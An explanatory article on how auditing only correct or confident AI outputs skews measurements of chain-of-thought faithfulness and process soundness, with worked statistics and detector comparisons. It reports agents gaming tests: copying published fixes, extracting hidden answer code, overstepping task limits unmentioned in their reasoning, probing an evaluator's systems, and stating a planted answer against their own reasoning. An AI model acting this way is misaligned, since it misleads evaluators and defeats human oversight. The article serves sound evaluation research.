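# When oversight only examines cases the model already gets right

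## What it means to audit only correct or confident outputs

Developers, government institutes and outside researchers audit AI systems to judge what they can do and how far to trust them. They examine a system's outputs and, where records exist, how it produced them. Auditors rarely examine every output, and many look only at those that were correct, that passed a test, or about which the model was confident. This choice is often reasonable, but it limits what they can learn, because the excluded cases may differ from the others and because a correct result can come from a bad process.

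*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of only passing runs. The researchers collected 3,810 such runs at the company Scale AI, all by AI agents (language models that carry out a task by issuing commands and reading the results) on five suites of test tasks. They left out runs that had failed or whose result they did not know, because they wanted to find out whether the agent had earned each pass. In one run, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had to make a change to Ansible, an open-source tool for managing computers. It searched the project's version history, found that Ansible's developers had already made the change, copied their solution, and received full marks from the tests.

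The evidence of copying was in the trajectory, the full record of an agent's run. A trajectory contains the chain of thought (the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer), the agent's actions, the results its tools returned and its final output. Luo and colleagues used LLM judges, language models instructed to grade another model's output or reasoning, rather than read thousands of trajectories themselves. One judge labelled each pass as legitimate or unearned, a second looked for grounds to overturn the label, and another model settled any disagreement. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 trajectories by hand. The two researchers agreed on the detailed label for 31 of them, and the judges' verdicts matched theirs on all 31.

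A chain of thought helps an auditor only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives reason to doubt that faithfulness. AISI gave models cybersecurity tasks with explicit limits, and the models often overstepped those limits without any reasoning about it in the chain of thought. Sometimes a model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway. An auditor therefore needs to see the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

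Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that the usual agent benchmark compares the final output with the expected result and reports a pass rate. Training or grading a model by its final result alone is called outcome supervision. Process supervision trains or grades a model by the individual steps it took, which costs more and has weaknesses of its own. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares the two as training methods for small models. Models rewarded only for outcomes made mistakes in derivation and arithmetic, while models rewarded only for steps wrote longer solutions that often contradicted themselves.

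### Four kinds of run

A run's outcome can be correct even if its process is unsound, and vice versa, so each run falls into one of four cells in this table. A process is "sound" if it meets the auditor's standard, which may concern valid steps, faithful reasoning or obedience to the rules of the task. The counts are for an invented set of 100 runs.

| Outcome and process | Runs | Auditor reads only successes | Auditor reads only failures | Evaluator scores outcomes and reads nothing |
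|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right outcome, sound process | 60 | Reads | Skips | Counts as success |
| Right outcome, flawed process | 15 | Reads | Skips | Counts as success |
| Wrong outcome, sound process | 5 | Skips | Reads | Counts as failure |
| Wrong outcome, flawed process | 20 | Skips | Reads | Counts as failure |

The Ansible run is one of the 15 that had a right outcome but were flawed. Lucky guesses also belong in this group, as do corrupt successes, in which an agent reaches the required end state while breaking a rule or misinforming the user. A faulty test can mark the outcomes of many sound runs as wrong. Kirgis and colleagues checked the 50 tasks of τ-Bench Airline, a simulation of airline customer service, and found errors in 25. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database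 or the grading. After they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

In the invented set, 35 of the 100 runs have a flawed process. The flaw rate is 20% among the 75 right answers and 80% among the 25 wrong ones, so an auditor who reads only one group will report that group's rate rather than 35%, even if they judge every run correctly. An evaluator who reads none of the runs can report 75% success but no flaw rate. The share of runs with a sound process is 80% among the successes and 65% in the whole set. This 15-point difference is the selection gap (the score on the kept outputs minus the score on all outputs), which disappears if right answers and sound processes are unrelated.

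An auditor can make two mistakes that are easy to confuse: leaving wrong outputs out of the sample, and treating a right outcome as evidence of a sound process. Suppose 75 of 100 runs succeed. One auditor reads only the successes, but reads them carefully. She finds 15 flawed runs and reports a rate of 20%. Another opens all 100 runs but approves every right answer without question. He finds 20 flawed runs, all of them failures, and also reports 20%. Their rates match, but they found none of the same flawed runs. She needs to add the failures to her sample, and he needs to check the process behind the right answers.

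Luo and colleagues examined only tasks that the models passed. Leaving out the failures did no harm to their main question, but it matters when they compare models. On one software benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 exploited the test on 36 of the 49 tasks it passed (73%), and its successor Fable 5.1 did so on 4 of 36 (11%). But an agent that stops copying the answer often fails the task instead, which removes the task from the count. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had exploited the test on 24 (67%). The change of sample therefore accounts for about 7 points of the 62-point fall.

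The choice can matter far more than that. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, tried to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The model cheated often; on one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was over 270 hours when METR counted the cheating runs as successes, and 11.3 hours when it counted them as failures, which is its standard method. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the informative long tasks then had no data. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding wrong answers damages an audit's sample in the same way as discarding cheating runs.

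How reliably a right answer indicates valid reasoning depends on the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used a language model to compare solutions to MATH-500 competition problems with reference solutions, and found that right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare. The paper's explanation is that a mathematical problem has so many possible wrong answers that bad reasoning is unlikely to reach the right one. But in *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), models gave the right answer to 80.1% of 146 olympiad problems, while human graders accepted the reasoning on only 39.7%. Harder problems, stricter graders, or both may explain the difference. On a new task, an auditor can't assume that right answers come from valid reasoning without reading some of them.

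### Why auditors filter

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls manual review of transcripts potentially "prohibitively time-consuming". The case study in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* shows why. Nine models made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them over 10,000 words long. METR (2025) gathered 10,919 transcripts for a public dataset of agent misbehaviour, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. The training team behind *Avalon-M1* (2026) ran automatic checks on between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days, but reconstructed the graded work only for the three best sessions in each of 147 environments, or at most 441 sessions a round.

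Saving effort is a good reason to read fewer runs, but a poor reason to read only the successes. Reading 75 runs drawn at random from the invented 100 takes about as much work as reading the 75 successes, and on average it gives the true flaw rate of 35%. A small random sample can still miss rare behaviour, so it makes sense to look for that among suspicious scores, as METR did. LLM judges have also made it easier to read everything. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) used one to help analyse all 1,300 runs, passing or not, and give each a suspicion score between 0 and 1. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, at the coding company Cursor, went further by hiding the outcomes of 731 trajectories from his automated auditor so that they could not bias its labels. He then compared the labels with the outcomes and found that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a published fix.

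A right answer also gives the auditor a baseline for comparison. Many tests of faithfulness change a step in the problem or the reasoning and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. If the original answer was wrong, a new wrong answer could be a response to the change or just another mistake. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, avoid this problem by using arithmetic problems, for which a program can compute the correct answer after any change, and they recommend scoring every output in that setting. Most tasks in ordinary language have no such program, so the case for keeping only correct outputs is stronger there.

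Errors also vary widely. The agents in *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, mostly succeeded in one way, by finding the relevant evidence, checking it and committing to an answer. Their 615 failed runs fell into six categories, led by reasoning errors (37.7%) and trouble with retrieval or tools (36.3%). Writing one standard for success is easier than writing six for failure. But the LLM judge that sorted these runs also identified some lucky successes, and a list of error types drawn only from failures doesn't show how common those are.

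The most principled reason to audit only correct or confident outputs is that users and companies act mainly on the outputs they accept, so an auditor may care less about the ones they would discard. Kirgis and colleagues discuss a blunter version, "a win is a win", the view that an agent succeeding by an unforeseen shortcut has still shown its ability. They reply that a benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut may stop working after a small change in the environment.

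I would add that acceptance in deployment is a different thing from correctness on a benchmark, because users usually have no answer key.

Agents raise a further problem because they act on the world before anyone accepts or rejects their output. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity task so that it had no solution. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Someone auditing only successes would have no reason to include that run. Misbehavior in failed runs is not unique to that case. Shetty and Jain (2025) found attempts to game GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up existing software, in about 30% of solutions. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of solutions, and roughly another 12% were hacks in runs that failed those tests.

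### Kinds of filter

Researchers use "filtering" to refer to several different rules. Pan and Pan compared the rules in 18 papers on chain-of-thought faithfulness and related subjects. They chose the papers to show the differences, so their review gives no estimate of how common each rule is. They also found that the rule can change within a paper. For example, Paul Bogdan and colleagues used only correct chains of thought in one analysis and a balance of correct and incorrect ones in another.

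A correctness filter keeps only outputs that a checker has accepted as right or passing, and checkers make mistakes. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software repairs, and found that an incorrect patch could pass the tests for 28.5% of them. On such tasks, a correctness filter can let in incorrect outputs.

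A confidence filter selects the outputs with the highest model confidence, so it doesn't need an answer key. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), Manas Pathak and colleagues sampled 16 solutions to each problem, ranked all the solutions together by the model's confidence, and assessed the reasoning in the top 10%. They chose these outputs because they expected people to trust them most in deployment. The resulting sample can include wrong answers given with high confidence and omit right answers given with low confidence.

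Selecting cases where two answers agree is different from selecting correct or confident ones. In a study that Pan and Pan review, Martin Tutek and colleagues kept the questions that a model answered the same way with and without a chain of thought. Both answers may be wrong, so this rule can keep errors that a correctness filter would remove.

Filters on training data take effect before any audit begins. Keheng Wang and colleagues, for example, allowed only examples with correct answers into their training pool but did not apply that restriction to the test set. The test score therefore still covers wrong answers, while the filter affects what the model learns. If some of the correct answers rest on bad steps, the model learns from those steps too.

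## How much scoring only correct answers inflates a faithfulness measurement

In the invented set of 100 runs, keeping only the successes raised the share with a sound process by 15 percentage points. Pan and Pan measured the selection gap for real language models, using arithmetic tasks on which a program can score both right and wrong answers. In their largest run, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, scored 50.7% on all its outputs and 58.1% on the correct ones, a gap of 7.4 points. The implications for other faithfulness tests depend on how this one works.

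### The test

Each task is a set of integer operations in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. Pan and Pan call it an arithmetic DAG (directed acyclic graph), a network of steps with no loops. In a small made-up example, S1 = 4 + 3, S2 = S1 × 2, S3 = S2 − 5, and the task is to find S3. The test has three versions of each task.

1. The model solves the original task step by step, and a program checks the final answer, which should be 9.
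2. The researchers replace one intermediate line with a new value, such as "S2 = 20 (given)", and leave the rest alone. The program reruns the later steps and finds the new right answer, 15. The model solves the edited task and passes if it answers 15.
3. The researchers make a placebo edit, which alters the task without changing its meaning (3 + 4 instead of 4 + 3, say). The right answer is still 9.

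Pan and Pan call a pass on the edited task counterfactual compliance. The idea is that a model that works through the steps will use the new value, while a model that got its answer another way, such as by copying a number from the prompt, will tend to miss it. The placebo changes only the wording. If a model also did worse on the placebo, its failures on the edited task might come from being thrown off by any change to the prompt rather than from ignoring the new value. Pan and Pan used the placebo to check their tasks, but they give no placebo score for any model, so sensitivity to changes in the prompt could also explain the failures below.

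The model attempts each version as a new task, without seeing its earlier chain of thought or an edited copy of it. The better-known mistake-insertion test of Tamera Lanham and colleagues instead inserts an error into the model's own reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Pan and Pan's score measures accuracy on a second, closely related problem. A model that can solve the original can probably solve the edited version too, whether or not its written reasoning produced either answer, so calling the score "faithfulness" overstates what it measures. The algebra of the selection gap holds for any pass-or-fail score, but the size of the gap could be quite different for a test that intervenes on the reasoning itself.

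### Deriving the gap

Let A equal 1 if the model passes the edited task and 0 if it fails. Let C equal 1 if its answer to the original task was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score on all outputs is the average of A, written E[A]. The score on correct outputs is the share of tasks where A and C are both 1, divided by the share where C is 1, or E[AC]/E[C]. The selection gap Δ is the difference between the two scores:

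Δ = E[AC]/E[C] − E[A]

Δ = (E[AC] − E[A]E[C]) / E[C]

Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The last line uses the definition of covariance, which is positive when passing the edited task and solving the original tend to go together. It also uses the fact that the average of a 0-or-1 variable is the probability that it equals 1. The derivation doesn't depend on how the model works or why A and C are related. The same formula covers a confidence filter, such as the one in the *Filtered Reasoning Score*, if C marks the outputs that the filter keeps.

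An equivalent form is easier to use. Call the accuracy p, the score on right answers F(right) and the score on wrong answers F(wrong). The score on all outputs is a weighted average, p × F(right) + (1 − p) × F(wrong). Subtracting it from F(right) leaves

Δ = (1 − p) × (F(right) − F(wrong))

The gap is the error rate times the difference in score between right and wrong answers, so it can never exceed the error rate. If a model is 99% accurate, a correctness filter can shift its faithfulness score by at most one point. On benchmarks that current models nearly solve, the filter barely changes the average.

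The average may be the wrong measure, though. If a model gets 990 of 1,000 tasks right, its faithfulness score on the ten wrong answers could be anywhere from 0% to 100% and change the overall score by at most one percentage point. If most of the damage in practice comes from wrong answers, an auditor wants to know whether the reasoning behind those ten would have revealed the error, and neither the filtered score nor the overall score shows that. Ten cases are also too few for a good estimate, so the auditor would have to collect more errors on purpose, most simply by setting harder tasks.

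The formula also shows how much information an auditor loses by never scoring wrong answers. GLM-5.3's accuracy was 51.5%, and its score on right answers was 58.1%. From these two figures alone, an auditor could conclude only that the overall score was between 29.9% (if every wrong answer failed the edited task) and 78.4% (if every one passed).

### The measured gaps

Pan and Pan publish the counts behind each score. These are the ones for GLM-5.3 on 1,000 tasks.

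| Original task | Passed edited task | Failed edited task | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 299 | 216 | 515 | 58.1% |
| Wrong answer | 208 | 277 | 485 | 42.9% |
| All | 507 | 493 | 1,000 | 50.7% |

Right answers score 15.2 points higher than wrong ones on average. Multiplying that difference by the error rate of 48.5% shows that scoring only correct answers inflates the measurement by 7.4 points. The covariance between score and correctness gives the same result. It is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515 = 0.0379, and dividing it by the accuracy of 0.515 gives 0.074.

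The model passed the edited version of 208 tasks after failing the original. Pan and Pan call these cases ambiguous, since they could reflect partly faithful reasoning or coincidence. A simpler explanation is that the edit can make a task easier by supplying a value the model would otherwise have to work out. On tasks with only one editable operation, GLM-5.3 solved 75% of the originals and 92% of the edited versions.

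Pan and Pan tested three more models that made enough mistakes for a comparison, one from Zhipu AI and two from DeepSeek, both Chinese developers. The scores on wrong answers in this table are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Tasks | Accuracy | All outputs | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 38.1% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |
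| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 50.7% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 42.9% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 47.1% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |

All four gaps are positive, but only those of GLM-5.3 (p < 0.0001) and DeepSeek-v4-flash (p = 0.046) are statistically significant. The other two models had fewer tasks and fewer errors, so the formula predicts small gaps for them, which are hard to detect. Pan and Pan estimate that confirming a 1.6-point gap would take more than 5,000 tasks.

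The main test, a Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, pools the four models without mixing their tasks together. It gives an odds ratio of 1.70, meaning the odds of passing the edited task were 1.7 times as high when the model had solved the original. The result holds when any one model is removed, but removing GLM-5.3 weakens it from p < 0.000001 to p = 0.025, so much of the evidence comes from that model.

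The filter also changes the order of the models. DeepSeek-v4-pro ranks first when all outputs are scored but third when only correct answers are. The top three scores on correct answers are within a point of each other, so the change is probably noise, but it would still appear in a leaderboard.

Two other models, Alibaba's qwen3.8-max and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, served as controls. They gave 20 and 17 usable answers to the original tasks, all of them correct, so the filter removed nothing and their gap is zero. This result checks the calculation but is not evidence about the effect. Despite their perfect scores on the original tasks, the models passed only 60.0% and 52.9% of the edited ones.

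Pan and Pan counted missing and unreadable responses to the edited tasks as failures, which may have introduced error. GLM-5.3 produced 72 such responses, 41 of them on tasks it had originally got wrong, so this rule lowers its score on wrong answers slightly more than its score on right ones. When Pan and Pan dropped these responses instead, the gap fell to 7.1 points for GLM-5.3 and from 1.6 to 0.9 for GLM-5.2, but all four gaps stayed positive. The result for DeepSeek-v4-flash is only just significant, so a choice like this could change whether it reaches significance.

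Anyone can recompute the gaps from the counts, but Pan and Pan have not released the models' responses, so outsiders can't tell why a model failed an edited task. For example, they can't tell whether it overlooked the new value or used it but made an arithmetic error.

### Task difficulty as a cause

The formula holds regardless of why solving the original is linked to passing the edited version. The most obvious reason is that tasks vary in difficulty, and the model is more likely to fail each version of a hard task. Scoring only correct answers therefore keeps mostly easy tasks. This effect, called difficulty confounding, raises the score even if correctness has no connection with faithfulness among tasks of equal difficulty.

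Pan and Pan used the number of editable operations in a task as a rough measure of its difficulty. GLM-5.3 solved 75% of the tasks with one editable operation and 30% of the tasks with eleven. One-operation tasks therefore make up 11.5% of the full set but 16.7% of the tasks it solved, while the share of eleven-operation tasks falls from 10.3% to 6.0%. Since the model passed 92% of the edited one-operation tasks, this shift toward easier tasks raises its filtered score.

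To find out how much of the gap this accounts for, they split the covariance in two. With D for the number of operations,

Cov(A, C) = Cov(E[A | D], E[C | D]) + E[Cov(A, C | D)]

The term before the plus sign measures how much accuracy and score vary together as the number of operations changes. The term after it measures how much they still vary together among tasks with the same number of operations. Dividing both terms by the accuracy splits GLM-5.3's gap of 7.36 points into 3.15 and 4.21, so the number of operations accounts for 42.8% of the gap.

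That percentage is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 26.8% to 69.1%. The equivalent figure for DeepSeek-v4-flash, 21.9%, has an interval too wide to be informative. When Pan and Pan classified the same GLM-5.3 tasks by how far the edit moved the right answer, the share came to 26.6%. The number of operations is also not a very good measure of difficulty, since GLM-5.3 passed 55% of the edited tasks with eleven operations but only 32% of those with seven.

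Pan and Pan don't explain the other 4.21 points. Much of that remainder may be difficulty that a count of operations doesn't capture. The original and edited tasks share most of their steps, so an awkward calculation in one is often in the other as well.

Pan and Pan found that giving more weight to hard tasks removed only part of the inflation caused by scoring only right answers. They weighted each right answer by the inverse of the chance of solving a task of that length. Depending on how they estimated that chance, the score fell from 58.1% to 56.4% or 55.5%, still well above the 50.7% on all outputs. It is therefore better to score the wrong answers too than to correct for their absence by reweighting.

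### Shortcuts and collider bias

A gap can also arise among tasks that are all equally hard, if the model has more than one way to get the answer. Suppose that, in 100 such tasks, the model relies on its written reasoning in 50 and has a shortcut, such as a remembered answer, in 50. If the two are independent, 25 tasks have both, 25 have only the reasoning, 25 have only the shortcut and 25 have neither. If either route always leads to the right answer and the model is always wrong without one, it gets 75 tasks right. It relied on its reasoning in 50 of those 75, so scoring only correct answers raises the measurement from 50% to 67%, an increase of 17 percentage points.

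A right answer in this example is a collider, a variable that two separate causes influence. Selecting on a collider creates a correlation between its causes. In the full set of 100 tasks, the model was equally likely to use its reasoning whether or not it had a shortcut. Among the 75 right answers, it must have used its reasoning when it had no shortcut, but it did so only half the time when it had one.

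Scoring only correct answers can also make a model look less faithful than it is. This happens when careful reasoning usually fails on hard tasks while shortcuts succeed, so the right answers come mostly from shortcuts. Pan and Pan give a simulated case in which this reverses the ranking of two models. One relies on its reasoning 45% of the time and the other 70%, but on correct answers alone they score 50.4% and 30.8%. The case needs a rather extreme assumption, that reasoning without a shortcut leads to the right answer once in a thousand attempts. When Pan and Pan raised that chance to 20%, only 6 of the 39,999 combinations of settings they tried produced a reversal.

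Pan and Pan planted a ready-made answer in the tasks. It was right 72% of the time, and they left it unchanged after the edit, so a model that copied it would often solve the original and fail the edited version. Their detector found no copying by the real models in the main runs. It would miss a model that copied a right answer without mentioning it, but a model that always copied would also have copied wrong answers, which the detector would have flagged. The detector can't rule out more selective use, such as taking the planted answer only when it looks plausible.

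They also calculated how large the gaps would be if shortcuts caused them, using the same simple assumptions as the example of 100 tasks. The predicted gaps were 11.7 points for GLM-5.2, 28.0 for DeepSeek-v4-pro, 47.7 for GLM-5.3 and 56.3 for DeepSeek-v4-flash, or about 6 to 12 times the measured gaps. GLM-5.3's accuracy (51.5%) and its score on all outputs (50.7%) are nearly equal, so under these assumptions almost every right answer must have come from reasoning that also passes the edit, but 216 of the 515 right answers failed it. For DeepSeek-v4-flash, the assumptions require shortcuts in a negative share of tasks, which is impossible. Difficulty explains the data better, although a weaker or messier form of shortcut-taking could still contribute.

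Some models copied a wrong value when a separate prompt presented it as "definitive" and instructed them to rely on it. DeepSeek-v4-pro gave that value in 12 of 12 usable cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 6 of 6 and Kimi K3 in 2 of 6, while GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-v4-flash never did. The samples are small and the instruction is artificial, but the results matter for audits because DeepSeek-v4-pro could derive the right value in its chain of thought and then give the planted one as its final answer. A correctness filter discards such a case because the answer is wrong, even though the mismatch between reasoning and answer is clear.

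### What other studies select

All these gaps come from synthetic arithmetic. Pan and Pan also tried logic circuits, but the models made almost no mistakes on them, and DeepSeek-v4-flash got 10 out of 10 right even with 300 gates. A trial with graph problems gave only three readable responses to 20 edited tasks. They did not measure the gap for questions in ordinary language, which much of the research on faithfulness uses. Their review of 18 papers does show which studies could have a gap of this kind and which use a different sort of selection rule.

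In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) kept only correct answers in one of their two analyses. They looked for illogical steps that models passed off as sound in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. In one solution, the model tested a single example for n = 2, claimed a "careful examination", and correctly concluded that only n = 1 works. The researchers excluded wrong answers to catch unfaithful reasoning rather than honest mistakes, and they treat their rates as a lower bound. This filter is reasonable for measuring how often a right answer rests on such a step.

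Scoring only correct answers is less suitable for comparing models. Of the 215 problems, Qwen 72B solved 41 and DeepSeek R1 solved 172, so their rates come from very different sets of problems. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length took fewer illogical shortcuts than ordinary models. Each of those reasoning models also solved more problems than its ordinary counterpart. Comparing each pair only on problems that both solved would remove the difference in samples.

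Their other analysis has no such filter and could not have worked with one. They asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, where the right answer is Yes to one and No to the other, and looked for models that systematically gave the same answer to both. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, said in 198 of 200 attempts that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When the researchers reversed the question, it said No again in 126 of 200 attempts. In the example they print, it answered the first question by comparing hemispheres and the reversed one by arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each answer looks reasonable on its own. The second is wrong, so a correctness filter would have removed it, along with the evidence it provides that the first is unfaithful.

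In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied which sentences in a chain of thought matter most. They had the model continue its solution 100 times from each sentence and measured how much the sentence changed the distribution of final answers. They used one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten problems from the MATH dataset that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. According to Pan and Pan, a further analysis on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, used only correct chains of thought.

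An equal split of right and wrong answers ensures that errors are included, but it doesn't match the model's usual output. GLM-5.2 was right on 79% of its arithmetic tasks. Weighting its right and wrong answers equally would lower its faithfulness score from 44.0% on all outputs to 41.8%. Bogdan and colleagues were comparing kinds of sentence, not estimating an overall rate, so the mismatch matters less for them than it would for a benchmark.

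In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) trained a model to forget the content of one reasoning step, then asked it for the answer again without a chain of thought. If the answer changed, the step had probably contributed to it. Instead of selecting questions the model got right, they kept only those it had originally answered the same way with and without a chain of thought, because only then could they be confident that it used the same reasoning both times. This rule excludes every question on which writing out the reasoning changed the answer, which is where the written reasoning most obviously had an effect. They list the restriction among their limitations.

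Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and checked whether a model's reasoning mentioned the hint when the model used it. They scored only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, since a model that ignored the hint had no use of it to mention. Some hints were right and some deliberately wrong, so the sample includes both right and wrong answers. Scoring only correct answers would exclude every case where the hint was wrong.

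*Towards Agentic Failure Analysis*, which is not among the 18 papers, builds the restriction into its definition of susceptibility, which is how often a misleading addition to the prompt turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Susceptibility therefore doesn't measure what the addition does to questions the model was already getting wrong. On grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same susceptibility (1.3% and 1.2%), but GPT-4o's reasoning referred to the misleading addition in 13.0% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4's in 75.0%.

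Several of the reviewed papers don't filter by correctness. Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues averaged the results of their tests of altered reasoning over all samples. The human annotations in FaithCoT-Bench cover both right and wrong answers, so we can see where unfaithful reasoning is most common.

Even researchers who score every output have to decide what counts as faithful. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. Two of them, a simple text search and an LLM judge, gave overall scores of 74.4% and 69.7%. That 4.7-point difference is larger than the selection gap in two of Pan and Pan's four models. Comparing two faithfulness scores therefore requires the same classifier as well as the same rule for choosing outputs.

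## Detecting unfaithful reasoning when the answer is wrong

An auditor who includes wrong answers still has to identify which ones have unfaithful reasoning. People can read a few hundred chains of thought closely, but a larger audit needs automatic detectors. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) tested several detectors separately on right and wrong answers. The detectors that used less compute had moderate success on right answers and no detectable success on wrong ones. An LLM judge did better on both, but it too was much weaker on wrong answers than on right ones.

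### Where the unfaithful reasoning is

The test needed responses that people had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful, which *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides. Its responses come from four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answering questions on logical deduction, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. Two experts read each chain of thought for signs that it did not reflect how the model reached its answer. Some chains seemed to justify an answer the model had already settled on. Others had gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. The most common sign was a skipped step.

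In one question, the model had to give the surname of a New Yorker called Bernie who became famous in the mid-1980s for a controversial act. It correctly chose Goetz, who shot four men on the subway in 1984, but it invented an incident in which a woman bit a man. The experts labelled the reasoning unfaithful because the model listed several candidates and gave no reason for its final choice. They would not have done so for the false story alone, because their instructions counted reasoning with factual errors as faithful if it truthfully represented how the model got its answer.

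These labels are informed judgements about text, since nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. The experts labelled each response separately, discussed the cases where they disagreed or were unsure, and discarded those they could not settle. Shen and colleagues report high agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97), but only after these steps, so the figure doesn't show how often the experts agreed before discussing the cases.

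Angdembay and colleagues used a later release of the data, with 1,303 responses that carry a full label.

| Answer | Faithful | Unfaithful | Total | Unfaithful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 682 | 107 | 789 | 13.6% |
| Wrong | 281 | 233 | 514 | 45.3% |
| All | 963 | 340 | 1,303 | 26.1% |

Wrong answers make up 39% of the responses but account for 69% of the unfaithful reasoning. An auditor who read only right answers would miss 233 of the 340 unfaithful cases and report a rate of 13.6% instead of 26.1%. This selection gap of 12.5 points is larger than any that Pan and Pan measured on arithmetic.

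The 69% figure depends on the version of the data. In their own paper, Shen and colleagues count 1,183 responses, of which 204 were wrong and unfaithful and 185 right and unfaithful, so only 52% of the unfaithful responses had wrong answers. Even in that version, reasoning was unfaithful for 52% of wrong answers and 23% of right ones. The public documentation also reversed the codes for right and wrong answers until July 2026, so anyone who relied on it would have swapped the two groups. Angdembay and colleagues found the mistake by comparing the codes with the models' stored answers.

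The share of unfaithful responses that reach the right answer may differ in other datasets. It is 31% in the table, but *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) found that 49.5% of chains with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. However, *GRACE* counts a step as unfaithful if it departs from a text the model was supposed to use, which is a different fault from a model misreporting its own reasoning.

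### How the detectors work

The step-removal detector deletes one step at a time and measures how far the model's confidence in its answer moves. For a chain with T steps and a final answer a, the score is

(1/T) × Σ |P(a | all steps) − P(a | all steps except step i)|

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 after reading all three of its steps. The probability stays at 0.9 without the first step, falls to 0.5 without the second, and falls to 0.7 without the third. The changes are 0, 0.4 and 0.2, so the score is 0.2. A high score was meant to indicate faithful reasoning, because the answer depends on the written steps.

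Prefix instability uses similar information. It adds the steps back one by one and measures how much the probabilities of the possible answers shift each time. Large shifts were again supposed to indicate that the steps matter.

Two other detectors use only the text. The entailment check uses a small language model to test whether each step follows from the question and the earlier steps, then counts the steps that don't. The premise graph records which earlier steps each step relies on and measures the graph's shape, such as how far back a step's premises are.

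The LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated unfaithfulness from 0 to 100. It was given the question, the answer options and the full response, but not the right answer. It was also told that a model can reach a wrong answer faithfully and rationalise a right one.

Angdembay and colleagues scored every detector by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen unfaithful response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A detector that scores below 0.5 tends to rate faithful responses as more suspicious, and reversing its scale turns an AUROC of 0.35 into 0.65.

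AUROC suits this comparison because it doesn't depend on how common unfaithful reasoning is. Shen and colleagues had compared eleven detectors by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful responses that the detector flags. F1 tends to rise with the proportion of unfaithful responses in the sample. Even random guessing scored from 10.1 to 46.8 out of 100 across their models and domains. Comparing F1 scores between a group that is 14% unfaithful and one that is 45% unfaithful would therefore be misleading.

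### Scores on right and wrong answers

| Detector | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step removal (scale reversed) | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.530 |
| Prefix instability (scale reversed) | 0.626 | 0.659 | 0.481 |
| Entailment check | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Premise graph (longest reach back) | 0.543 | 0.562 | 0.493 |
| LLM judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| Flag every wrong answer | 0.696 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

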